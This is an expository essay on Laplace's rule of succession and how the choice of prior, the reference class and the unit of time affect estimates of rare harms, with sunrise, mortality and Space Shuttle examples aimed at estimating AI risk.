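# Laplace's Uniform Prior and the Estimation of AI Risk

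## Laplace's sunrise calculation and what it assumes

The rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance that an event will happen on the next occasion from the number of times it has happened before. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) first stated it in 1774. It became famous, and later notorious, after he used it in an 1814 book for general readers to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day in recorded history.

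The formula appeals to people who have to estimate rare risks. If a harm has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, which is rarely a believable estimate of the risk. Laplace's formula instead gives a small positive chance of harm, which shrinks as the safe record grows. Many of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) have a short record or none, so the formula is a natural place to begin. How much to trust the result depends on two assumptions behind the formula.

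A trial is an occasion on which the event could happen, such as a day, a flight, a mile of driving or a single response from a language model. A prior is a probability distribution that describes someone's opinion about an unknown quantity before they see the data. Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of the unknown rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

### The calculation as Laplace published it

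Laplace (1902) wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of his 1814 book, that when the probability of an event is unknown, "we may suppose it equal to any value from zero to ...". He took recorded history to span 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on every one. His rule therefore gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise the next day, or a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that it would not.

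In the next sentence of the book, which is less well known, Laplace wrote that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who recognises the principle that governs days and seasons and who "sees that nothing at the present moment can arrest the course of it". (The translators rendered *principe régulateur*, a regulating principle, as "principal regulator". Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, objects that this brings in a hint of God that is foreign to Laplace.) So 1,826,214 to 1 was the answer for a person who had counted sunrises and knew nothing else about them, not Laplace's own estimate. Critics have often quoted the bet without this qualification, and Zabell thinks the bet has perhaps earned Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote.

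The concession fits the general account of probability in the book's previous chapter, where Laplace says that probability depends partly on people's ignorance and partly on their knowledge. He gives the example of three urns, A, B and C, one of which holds only black balls while the other two hold only white. A person who knows only this should give a chance of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from urn C. If they learn that urn A holds white balls, the chance rises to 1/2, and if they learn that urn B does too, it becomes a certainty, although the contents of urn C have not changed.

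### Deriving the rule

Laplace's method works back from events to their possible causes. One lists the causes, weights each by how probable it makes the observed events, and averages their predictions using those weights. Laplace first tried this on an urn with two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. The chance of two whites is 1/4 if the urn holds one white ball and one black, and 1 if both balls are white. Dividing each figure by their total of 5/4 gives weights of 1/5 and 4/5. The chance of white on a third draw is then (1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1), or 9/10.

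For the sunrise, the possible causes are all the rates between 0 and 1, so integrals replace the sums. The steps are otherwise the same.

1. Let p be the unknown chance of the event on any one trial. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1.
2. Suppose that p stays the same from trial to trial and that, for any given p, the outcome of one trial has no influence on another. A particular sequence of n trials with s events in it then has probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.
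3. Nobody knows p, so average this over all its values: ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!.
4. Do the same for that sequence followed by one more event: ∫₀¹ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!.
5. Divide the result of step 4 by the result of step 3. Almost everything cancels, and the chance of the event on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With 1,826,213 sunrises in 1,826,213 days, the formula gives 1,826,214/1,826,215, which is Laplace's bet. With no trials, s and n are both zero and the formula gives 1/2, which comes from the uniform prior alone. One can also read the formula as the proportion of events in the real record after adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event.

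### Records without a single harm

For a harm that has not yet happened, s is zero. After n event-free trials the chance of harm on the next trial is

1/(n + 2).

Usually the more pressing matter is the chance of harm over some longer period, say the next m trials. The chance that all of them pass safely is the product (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1). Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one harm in the next m trials is therefore

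m/(n + m + 1).

Suppose a delivery robot has made 98 trips without hurting anyone. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that it hurts someone on the next trip is 1/100. The chance of at least one injury is 50/149, about 34 per cent, over the next 50 trips and 99/198, or one half, over the next 99. A known, constant rate of 1 per cent would give higher chances, about 39 and 63 per cent. The rule gives lower ones because each further safe trip would reduce the estimate for the trip after it.

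The rule gives an even chance of at least one harm whenever the future stretch is one trial longer than the harm-free record, as it did for the 99 trips. For sunrises, the rule has absurd consequences. The economist John Maynard Keynes recorded that a German philosopher named Bobeck had used Laplace's figures to put the chance that the sun rises every day for the next 4,000 years at no more than 2/3. Zabell redid the calculation and got 0.56, so the same reasoning gives a one-in-1.8-million chance of a missed sunrise tomorrow and a 44 per cent chance of at least one in the next 4,000 years. Over a long enough period, the chance of a missed sunrise approaches certainty, because the uniform prior assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero.

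### Equal likelihood of all rates

One of the derivation's two assumptions is the uniform prior, which commits its user to many claims about the unknown rate, even though it looks like an absence of opinion. *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* (Norton, 2024) lists some of them. Under this prior, the rate is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6, and half as likely to lie in either range as between 0.5 and 0.7. It is almost sure to lie below 0.99.

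For harms, the low end of the scale matters more. A person who adopts the uniform prior is 99 per cent sure, before the first trial, that the harm will occur more often than once in 100 trials, and 99.9 per cent sure that it will occur more often than once in 1,000. Hardly anyone believes this of a new aircraft or medicine. The prior's effect on the estimate eventually becomes small as the record of trials grows, but it is still large when the record is short.

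Some problems do justify the assumption, and Norton constructs one. An urn holds a very large number of biased coins, with every degree of bias equally common. Someone takes out a coin at random, tosses it 1,826,213 times and gets heads every time. The odds of heads on the next toss are then 1,826,214 to 1. The assumption is justified here because the urn does contain an even spread of biases. Norton objects that we hardly ever have such a fact in real problems.

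### Exchangeable trials

The derivation also assumed that one rate governs all the trials and that no trial affects another. A weaker condition, exchangeability, can replace this assumption and is easier to judge in practice. Trials are exchangeable if every ordering of the same results is equally probable.

Suppose there is a row of urns, each holding 100 balls. The first holds no black balls, the next holds one, and so on up to an urn in which all 100 are black. A black ball stands for a harm. Someone picks an urn out of sight and draws its balls one at a time in random order, without putting any back. Because the order is random, an onlooker who has seen 20 draws needs to remember only how many balls were black, not when they were drawn.

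Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved that every finite exchangeable series is equivalent to a procedure of this kind, with some set of probabilities for the choice of urn. Zabell uses this result to separate the two assumptions. Exchangeability means that the balls are drawn in random order, and the uniform prior adds that each urn was equally likely to be picked. Together they give Laplace's formula exactly, without requiring an infinite series of trials or an "unknown chance" behind them. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had published this finite version in 1799, and the English philosopher C. D. Broad derived it again in 1918. They were surprised that the answer did not depend on the number of balls in the urn.

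Zabell shows that sunrises are not exchangeable by comparing two unlikely futures. In one, the sun rises tomorrow but not the day after. In the other, it fails to rise tomorrow but rises the day after. If sunrises were exchangeable, the two futures would be equally probable, because each contains one sunrise and one failure. Yet anybody would call the second far less likely. Norton explains that the sun appears to rise because the Earth turns, and only a cosmic catastrophe could stop the Earth from turning. Sunrises would continue daily until such a catastrophe and then stop. An estimate of the danger has to start from what astronomers know about stray bodies near the Earth, and a count of past sunrises contains little of that information.

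Norton's other example, waking up in the morning, is more useful for thinking about harms because actuaries know the right answer. A man of twenty has woken on about 7,300 mornings, so the rule puts his chance of failing to wake tomorrow at about 1 in 7,300, while American mortality tables imply about 1 in 311,000. A woman of a hundred has woken on about 36,500 mornings, so the rule puts her chance at about 1 in 36,500, while the tables imply about 1 in 1,000. The rule overstates the young man's risk by a factor of about 40 and understates the old woman's by nearly as much. It also gets the trend backwards, because its estimate of the risk falls as a person ages.

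The estimate for the young man is wrong mainly because of the uniform prior, which ignores what actuaries knew long before his first birthday, that daily death rates for children and young adults are tiny. The estimate for the centenarian is wrong mainly because it assumes exchangeability. Her record is five times as long as his but far more misleading, because the mornings on which she woke at thirty are poor evidence about mornings at a hundred.

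### An old and familiar caveat

Laplace's concession would not have surprised his contemporaries, because by 1814 philosophers had argued over the sunrise for 75 years. In 1739 David Hume wrote that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price, a British moral philosopher and expert in actuarial science, seems to have been the first to attach numbers to the example. He prepared his late friend Thomas Bayes's essay on chances for publication. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote about half of the published paper, including all of its numerical examples.

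Price imagined a person "just brought forth into this world" who sees the sun for the first time, loses it at nightfall and has no idea whether it will come back. Price calculated that after one return, the odds are 3 to 1 that the chance of another is better than even. His odds describe where the unknown rate lies, whereas Laplace averaged over all possible rates to get a single probability for the next day. Price also left the first sunrise out of his count. Stigler explains that the newcomer could not have wondered about sunrises before seeing one, so the first only raises the question, and only later ones count as evidence. The same caution applies when counting occurrences of any harm that people began to study because it had just happened.

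Price warned that these deductions suppose "a previous total ignorance of nature". Zabell reads the story of the newcomer as Price's way of stressing how artificial this assumption is. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet took the same precaution in a similar calculation about the tides, imagining an observer who had never seen the sea rise. Price still used the artificial case to answer Hume's argument against miracles. In 1767 he supposed that the tide had come in on schedule a million times without fail. He showed that there remained an appreciable chance it would fail at some point, because even a long perfect record is compatible with a small rate of failure.

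Augustus De Morgan, the English mathematician who did most to spread Laplace's work in Britain, turned the caveat into a general principle. He called the formula the rule "of a pure induction", meaning an inference from repetition alone, and held that its results are "merely minima which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". He was thinking of events that keep happening, like sunrises. For a harm that keeps not happening, the principle is reversed, so 1/(n + 2) is a maximum and further knowledge can only lower it.

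That reading is too generous as a general principle, though it appeals to anyone who wants to argue that a technology is safer than its short record can prove. It holds only when the further knowledge is reassuring, as knowledge of the Earth's rotation is. The mortality tables are further knowledge too, and for a hundred-year-old woman they raise the estimate to more than thirty times what the rule gives.

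### Does ignorance justify equal probabilities?

The uniform prior rests on what Keynes named the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities are equally probable if a person has no reason to favour one over another. The most damaging criticism of this principle came from the English logician George Boole in 1854 and from Johannes von Kries (1853–1928), a physiologist at Freiburg, in his 1886 book on the principles of probability. Rosenthal and Seck note in *Johannes von Kries's Conception of Probability, its Roots, Impact, and Modern Developments* that the book had considerable influence in its time. Boole and von Kries objected, in short, that knowing nothing about an event does not tell a person that its chance is one half, or that all its possible rates deserve equal weight.

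In practice, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and ignorance alone gives no correct way to divide them. Laplace discussed the example of finding the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin. He counted four equal possibilities, three of them favourable, and answered 3/4. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert had reasoned that a head on the first toss makes the second unnecessary, so he counted only three possibilities (a head at once, a tail and then a head, and two tails) and answered 2/3. Laplace was right, but only because he knew something about coins, namely that a head on the first toss is as likely as the other two cases together.

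With an unfamiliar harm there may be no such knowledge to appeal to. Take the delivery robot again, and suppose that an analyst sorts its trips into three kinds where there were two before: trips that injure a person, trips that damage property, and trips that do neither. Laplace and De Morgan both knew the version of the rule for several categories. The chance that the next trial falls in a given category is the number of past trials in that category plus one, divided by the number of all past trials plus the number of categories. Before the first trip the chance of some harm is now 2/3, where it would have been 1/2 if the analyst had lumped the two harms together. After 98 safe trips it is 2/101 where it was 1/100. The estimate has nearly doubled, and the analyst has learned nothing new about the robot. (Laplace's choice of the day as his unit of counting was a decision of the same sort.)

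Defenders of the principle often replied that such examples tacitly assume some knowledge, and that the principle applies only where there is none. Zabell considers this defence fatally flawed, because understanding the description of an event already involves knowing something about it. Keynes showed where the defence leads by asking whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half for a person who cannot read Arabic.

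Von Kries and others retreated to a stricter requirement, the principle of cogent reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable only when people know something about them and that knowledge is evenly balanced. The faces of a well-made die meet the requirement. Zabell thinks this was Laplace's position all along, given Laplace's remark that probability depends on knowledge as well as ignorance. But the principle is hard to state without circularity, because "evenly balanced" comes close to meaning "giving equal probabilities".

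In the weaker version that Zabell finds satisfactory, possibilities are equally probable when somebody judges them to be so. That judgement is an input to the calculation and can't be derived from logic or ignorance. This answers the objection that the uniform prior gets something from nothing, but it also means the prior isn't neutral. A person who applies Laplace's rule to a harm has judged all rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and has to be ready to defend that judgement like any other.

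Norton goes further and argues that if the background facts do not support a prior, nobody can say how probable the event is on the next trial. He also shows that considering every possible prior at once does not solve the problem, because some prior will yield any given probability between 0 and 1, even after a million trials without the event. His logic is hard to fault, but his conclusion is of little help to a regulator or an insurer who must act on some estimate. It is more practical for them to state their choice of prior openly and check how much the estimate depends on it.

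The estimate often depends heavily on the choice of prior. The English logician W. E. Johnson derived a family of rules from a weaker assumption than Laplace's. For an event with two outcomes and a record of n trials without the event, the rules take the form k/(n + 2k), where k can be any positive number. Laplace's rule sets k to 1. Setting k to 0.1 gives the robot with 98 safe trips a chance of harm of about 1 in 1,000 on its next trip, a tenth of Laplace's figure. De Finetti proved that a long enough record brings people with different priors closer to the observed frequency, provided they agree that the trials are exchangeable. But after a million safe trips, analysts using these two values of k would still give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, even though they would agree that the rate is close to zero.

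To estimate the risk of a harm from AI, we therefore need to know which assumption fails and whether that makes the estimate too high or too low. Engineers may have good reason, before any trials, to think that high rates of harm are implausible. In that case 1/(n + 2) is too high, as it was for the man of twenty. But AI systems, their users and their tasks change from one version to the next. If the coming trials are more dangerous than the past ones, the estimate may be too low, as it was for the woman of a hundred. Both can be true of the same system, and then the direction of the error depends on which effect is larger.

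## How knowledge of a mechanism changes the calculation

Laplace thought a sunrise was far more probable to anyone who understands what makes the sun rise, but he gave no figure. Such knowledge can change the shape of the prior, put weight on a rate of exactly zero, or change which past days count as evidence about tomorrow. Changing the prior usually lowers the estimate for a harm that nobody has seen, but changing what counts as evidence can raise it, sometimes enormously.

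In Laplace's sunrise example, the event comparable to a harm is a missed sunrise. It did not occur on any of the 1,826,213 days in his record, so his rule puts the chance of it occurring tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

### The shape of the prior

The usual replacement for a uniform prior is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and the probability density at a rate p is proportional to

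pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

When a and b are both 1, this has the same value for every p, so the uniform prior belongs to the family. Raising b shifts the curve towards low rates, and raising a shifts it towards high ones. Updating takes only addition. A record of s events in n trials multiplies the curve by pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, which gives another beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + n − s. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average of that distribution,

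(s + a)/(n + a + b).

The parameters therefore act as counts of imaginary earlier trials, a with the event and b without it. Laplace's prior sets both to 1. The parameters need not be whole numbers, and Johnson's rules, k/(n + 2k), are the cases where a = b = k.

An astronomer will not accept a 1 in 2 chance of a missed sunrise, even as a starting point. Suppose she judges her knowledge of the solar system to be as informative as a trillion imaginary days with one missed sunrise. Her estimate is then 1 in a trillion before she looks at any record, and Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises lower it by less than two parts in a million. Laplace's ignorant observer, by contrast, bases the estimate almost entirely on those 5,000 years.

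Two people can also agree on the chance of a missed sunrise on the first day and still reach very different estimates from the same record. Suppose both put that chance at one in a million. A starting estimate like this is called the first-trial probability, and Tom Davidson later built forecasts of human-level AI around that quantity. One of them sets a at 1 and b at 999,999, which expresses confidence that the rate is near one in a million. Laplace's record then lowers the estimate only to 1 in 2.8 million. The other sets a at 0.000001 and b at 0.999999, which puts almost all the probability on rates very close to zero but leaves a remote chance that sunrises are quite unreliable. The record all but rules out unreliable sunrises, and the estimate drops to 1 in 1.8 trillion. Anyone who turns knowledge of a mechanism into a prior has to decide both how likely the event seems at the outset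 and what kind of doubt remains.

Harold Jeffreys, an English geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior in 1946 that sets a and b to 1/2. He wanted a rule that gives consistent answers however one expresses the rate, and his does. A prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over odds, so an analyst who starts from "all odds are equally likely" will disagree with Laplace. Jeffreys's prior is U-shaped and gives about 6 per cent probability to rates below 1 in 100, where the uniform prior gives 1 per cent. After n event-free trials the chance of the event is 1/(2n + 2), which for the sunrise is 1 in 3,652,428, almost exactly half of Laplace's figure.

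Both are ignorance priors, meant to express no knowledge of the rate. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) ask in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* why they give different answers from the same data if both really express ignorance. The factor of two between their answers is small compared with the differences that real knowledge produces, but it suggests that neither prior is the uniquely correct way to express ignorance.

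Ristad (1995), in *A Natural Law of Succession*, argued that no rule that adds the same imaginary count to every outcome can suit the sunrise. People trust astronomy more than the record of past sunrises, but trying to reflect that trust by adding a trillion imaginary sunrises and a trillion imaginary failures makes tomorrow's sunrise roughly an even bet. Unequal counts like the astronomer's avoid this problem, but Ristad also objected that anyone who must study celestial mechanics to choose the parameters may as well ignore the observations. That is about right for sunrises. It is less true of a new technology, where knowledge of the design might be worth a few hundred imaginary trials and the real record might be just as long.

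### Some weight on a rate of exactly zero

A 1 in 1.8 million chance of a missed sunrise is very high. Ristad points out that it is five times the chance of winning a New Jersey lottery in which players choose six numbers out of 46. A different beta prior can make tomorrow's figure arbitrarily small, but every beta prior, including the uniform one, makes a missed sunrise certain eventually, because it gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. De Morgan noticed the problem in 1847. After 100 instances that all agree, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all agreeing, which he called "at variance with all our notions".

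Zabell writes that Broad's 1918 version of this result looked like a serious setback for Laplace's account of induction and prompted the early work of Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch. In 1921 they argued that a general law, such as "the sun always rises", should have some prior probability of its own. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a formula in 1932, with a short derivation. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, think later writers entirely forgot this contribution.

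1. Give a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the sun never fails, so that p is exactly zero. Spread the other 1/2 evenly over the rates from 0 to 1.
2. If the sun never fails, n event-free days are certain. If the rate comes from the uniform part, their probability is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).
3. The two hypotheses started level, so the record now favours "never" by n + 1 to 1. The probability of "never" is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves 1/(n + 2) for the uniform part.
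4. A missed sunrise can happen only under the uniform part, where Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2). Multiplying the two gives

1/(n + 2)².

With this prior, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is about 3 in 10 trillion. A person would need only 1,350 sunrises, less than four years' worth, to be as confident about the next one as Laplace's rule would make them after 5,000 years. The long-run forecast changes even more. The chance that the sun ever fails to rise is now 1 in 1,826,215, the same chance that Laplace's rule gives for tomorrow alone.

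The half-and-half split is only a convention. If the weight on zero is w, the chance of the event becomes

(1 − w)/[(n + 2)(nw + 1)].

(Haldane's paper has 1 instead of 1 − w in the numerator, presumably a misprint.) Compared with the even split, the chance of a missed sunrise tomorrow is a hundred times higher if w is 1 per cent, at about 3 in 100 billion, and a hundred times lower if w is 99 per cent. All of these estimates are far below Laplace's, because with any fixed weight on zero, the estimate from a long record is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the record's length.

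Wagenmakers and colleagues and Ristad reach similar formulas from different starting points. In one variant that Wagenmakers and colleagues consider, "always rises" and "never rises" each get a probability of 1/4, and the chance of a missed sunrise after n sunrises is 2/[(n + 2)(n + 3)]. Ristad's rule for predicting sequences of symbols gives 2/(n² + n + 2). He presents it as a way to make sensible sunrise predictions without any knowledge of celestial mechanics. In place of that knowledge, the rule assumes that sequences tend to use only some of the available symbols, which gives an unbroken run of sunrises a probability of 1/4, however long the run is.

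Combining the two kinds of reassurance can, oddly, raise the estimate. Suppose someone keeps the weight of 1/2 on zero but replaces the uniform part with a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 10, because if sunrises can fail, they probably fail rarely. This lowers the estimate for a short record but raises it tenfold for Laplace's, to about 3 in a trillion. A long run of sunrises is strong evidence that they never fail only if frequent failures would be expected under the alternative, and fewer are expected under the beta distribution than under the uniform one.

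Putting prior weight on a failure rate of zero reflects the idea that the Earth's rotation leaves no room for random daily failures. But it also leads to near-certainty that the sun will rise forever, and astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. Laplace was more careful when he wrote that nothing "at the present moment" can stop the course of the days. A mechanism often justifies a rate close to zero for as long as conditions stay the same, so a long-term estimate depends heavily on whether they will.

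### Which days belong in the record

In Tromsø, in northern Norway, the sun stays below the horizon from late November to mid-January. Someone who had kept Laplace's record of sunrises in Paris and moved to Tromsø at the end of November would put the chance of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1.8 million, but the sun would not rise for seven weeks. Someone who knew how the Earth's axis is tilted could have predicted the dates to the day.

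The Paris record was accurate, but it belonged to a different reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which a rate is taken. Someone who knows the mechanism, in this case the tilt, can see that latitude and season matter and that the recorded days are no guide to the new ones. This correction can raise or lower an estimate. A person who had spent the winter in Tromsø, for example, would greatly underestimate the chance of a sunrise in Paris. When a record contains no events, however, the estimate is already low, so a change of conditions can raise it further than it can lower it.

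Often nobody is sure whether conditions have changed. Let c be the probability that they have changed so much that the old record is worthless, and let r be the chance of the event under the new conditions. The overall estimate is then

(1 − c) × (estimate from the old record) + c × r.

If the old estimate is 3 in 10 trillion, c is one in a million, and the uniform prior sets r at 1/2 because no trials have taken place under the new conditions, the total is about 1 in 2 million. A one-in-a-million doubt about the relevance of the record therefore removes nearly all of the reduction achieved by putting weight on zero. The chance that a mechanistic argument is wrong enters the sum in the same way. Someone who knew what the change was could probably improve on an r of 1/2, but c × r is still much larger than the old estimate unless r is also tiny.

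Conditions can also change partially. One simple adjustment is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the 1,826,213 sunrises each count as a thousandth of a sunrise under present conditions, n falls to about 1,826 and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 1,828. The fraction has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, since the old record can't be used to tell how closely the future will resemble it.

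### The unit of time

The sun rises once a day, so it's natural to treat each day as a trial. But many harms can happen at any moment, so the analyst has to choose whether to count years, months or days, and an ignorance prior gives a different answer for each choice.

If a harm has not happened in four years of observation, counting by years gives n = 4 and a 1/6 chance that it happens in the fifth year. Counting by months gives 48 event-free trials with 12 to come, so the formula m/(n + m + 1) gives 12/61. The choice of unit has a much larger effect on what an analyst must have believed before the record began than on these estimates.

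| Length of a trial | Chance of the event in the fifth year | Chance in the first year, before any record |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1/6 (16.7%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| One month | 12/61 (19.7%) | 12/13 (92.3%) |
| One day | 365/1,826 (20.0%) | 365/366 (99.7%) |

A uniform prior over monthly rates assigns a 90 per cent probability to rates above 10 per cent. A monthly rate of 10 per cent implies a 72 per cent chance of the event over a year, so the person who counts months starts out 90 per cent sure that the yearly chance is above 72 per cent, while the person who counts years is only 28 per cent sure of this. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) make the same point in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* with two seismologists in an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and the other as ten. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet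 decade a probability of 1/2, while the second gave it 1/11.

Jeffreys's prior has the same problem, although he designed it to be independent of scale. Its results stay the same however a given rate is expressed, but using years instead of months changes the trial itself. With monthly trials it implies an 84 per cent chance of the event in the first year, and with yearly trials 50 per cent.

Putting weight on zero makes the estimate depend even more on the length of a trial. After the four event-free years, the half-and-half prior gives a 2.8 per cent chance of the event in the fifth year if one counts in years, 0.4 per cent in months and about 0.01 per cent in days. The estimate approaches zero as the trials get shorter, because the uniform alternative to "never" implies an event almost at once, and a few days without one are enough to discredit it. The sunrise figure of 3 in 10 trillion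 also depends on the length of a trial. The half-and-half prior puts the chance of any missed sunrise in the coming year at about 1 in 9 billion if one counts days, but at 1 in 25 million if one treats each of the 5,000 years as a single trial.

### A rule for continuous time

Sevilla and Erdil looked for a prior that does not depend on the unit of time. If events arrive at an average rate λ, the only density that keeps its form when one switches from years to months is proportional to 1/λ. Its total is infinite because it puts too much weight on both very high rates and rates near zero. A record with some events makes the total finite, but a record with none leaves the infinity near zero, and the formula then gives no chance of an event at any time in the future. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd.

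For event-free records they therefore return to Laplace's rule and let the trials shrink. Divide each year into k equal trials. An event-free record of T years has kT trials and the next t years have kt, so the chance of at least one event is

kt/(kT + kt + 1) = t/(T + t + 1/k).

As k grows, 1/k vanishes and leaves

t/(T + t).

After four years without an event, the formula gives a 1/5 chance of one in the fifth year, whether time is measured in years or seconds. A period without an event has a 50% chance of ending before it doubles in length. Sevilla and Erdil also derive the formula by giving simpler hypotheses more prior weight. If s events have occurred in a period of length T fixed beforehand, the chance of no further event in the following time t is T/(T + t) raised to the power s + 1. If the period begins with the first event, the power is s, for the same reason that Price left out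 the first sunrise.

They warn that the formula still contains an imaginary event, which they call a "virtual success", and that this event makes low rates artificially unlikely. They expect the rule to perform particularly badly when people have good reason to expect a long wait but have observed for only a short time. After a single day without an event, the rule gives a 365/366 chance of one in the next year. They prefer methods that use such prior knowledge where it exists.

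The formula fixes only the problem with units, so it does not improve the sunrise estimate. After 5,000 years of sunrises, it gives a 4,000/9,000, or 44 per cent, chance of at least one failure in the next 4,000 years, the same as Laplace's rule. The choice of unit hardly matters with a record that long. The error comes from treating the sunrise as an event about which nobody knows anything.

### Is there a right answer for someone who knows nothing else?

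In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), published five years after his death, the American physicist Edwin Jaynes treated every probability as a conclusion from particular information. On this view, Laplace's rule correctly answers the narrow question of what to expect when one knows only the past record and that both outcomes are possible. Someone who also knows the astronomy behind sunrise is asking a different question, as Laplace had recognised.

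Laplace's rule assumes that both outcomes are known to be possible. For someone who does not know even that, Jaynes recommended a prior with a and b at zero, which adds no imaginary trials. He had in mind cases such as a chemist who drops an unknown compound into water. If the first sample dissolves, the chemist expects every other sample to dissolve. For sunrises, the same prior would give a failure zero probability after a single morning. So a person who uses Laplace's rule for a harm nobody has seen should have some positive reason to think that the harm can happen. With the sunrise, it's hard to have such a reason without knowing too much for the rule to apply. People who know enough astronomy to see that a stray body could hit the Earth and prevent a sunrise also know that such collisions are extremely rare.

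In *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007) develop a method that divides the context of a problem into "circumstances". They offer it as a complement, and in some cases an alternative, to de Finetti's approach through exchangeability. For the sunrise, one circumstance might be a clear path for the Earth and another a large body on course to hit it. An astronomer can say something about how probable each circumstance is and what would happen to the sunrise in each. This division is closer to Laplace's original method of listing causes than a uniform prior over abstract rates is, because each circumstance is a state of the world that someone can investigate.

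Norton denies that the narrow question has an answer, since he allows no probability without background facts to support it. Geneticists can calculate how probable it is that a DNA sample came from a randomly chosen donor, because they know how common the genes are in the population. Laplace's observer has no such facts. To make this clear, Norton suggests speaking only of a long run of successes, because the word "sunrise" brings in knowledge that the calculation is supposed to leave out. He thinks even a probability of one half for the next occasion would be unjustified, because it amounts to expecting the event in roughly half of all similar situations.

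The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet wrote that people expect the sun to rise tomorrow for the same kind of reason that they expect not to draw the one black ball from among ten million white ones. As Zabell recounts, Prevost and L'Huilier soon objected that a child or an animal also expects familiar events to recur, without calculating. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand later added that the chance of a sunrise varies from person to person, unlike the chance of drawing the black ball.

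Jaynes and Norton hardly differ about the real sunrise, since both would refer the question to an astronomer. They disagree about Price's newcomer, who knows only the number of sunrises so far. Jaynes would have the newcomer use Laplace's probability for the next sunrise, but Norton would not assign one. Norton's position is the safer guide to what the evidence supports, but it gives no way to distinguish a newcomer who has seen ten sunrises from one who has seen ten million, and most people would trust the second newcomer's expectations more.

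Martin and colleagues use no prior and offer the newcomer a range instead of a single number. For each candidate rate, they calculate the probability, if that rate were true, of getting a record that fits it no better than the actual record does. This probability is the rate's "possibility", and it is a p-value, the standard measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the data. The possibility of a range of rates is the highest possibility of any rate in it. The method guarantees that the true rate will get a possibility of 5 per cent or less in at most 5 per cent of cases.

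After ten successes in ten trials, failure rates from zero to about 27 per cent have a possibility above 5 per cent. The claim that the failure rate lies between 10 and 30 per cent has a possibility of 0.42 and a lower bound of zero, so the record is compatible with the claim but does not positively support it. Laplace's uniform prior would assign the claim a probability of 29 per cent. For a single estimate, Martin and colleagues choose the one that minimises the worst expected error that the possibilities allow. For records of up to 30 successes without a failure, their estimate generally falls between those of Laplace and Jeffreys, and after two successes it equals Laplace's estimate of a 0.75 success rate.

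Applied to 1,826,213 sunrises, the method allows any daily failure rate from zero to about 1 in 600,000. That range includes both Laplace's estimate and 3 in 10 trillion, as well as any figure an astronomer is likely to give. It shows what can be learned from counting alone more accurately than a single number would, but it won't help anyone choose between estimates that differ by a factor of a million. Martin and colleagues concede that it is "quite unrealistic" to assume no prior knowledge, and they are working on ways to include some. Their method also assumes that nothing changes from one trial to the next, so the same bounds would mislead the traveller who applied the Paris record to Tromsø.

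## The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The sunrise is a poor guide to cases where people who claim to understand a mechanism may be wrong, because knowledge of the Earth's rotation is so well tested. The Space Shuttle is a better guide, because its managers made such a claim and an accident tested it. The Shuttle was an American spacecraft that carried crews and cargo into orbit between 1981 and 2011. Two solid-fuel rockets, called boosters, provided most of the thrust at launch. By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle or a crew. On the 25th flight, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the boosters, and the orbiter Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

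After 24 Shuttle flights without a loss, Laplace's rule gives a 1/26 chance, or about 4 per cent, of a loss on the next flight. NASA managers put the chance at 1 in 100,000, nearly 4,000 times lower. They would have needed to know a great deal about the Shuttle to justify the difference.

### Where the estimates came from

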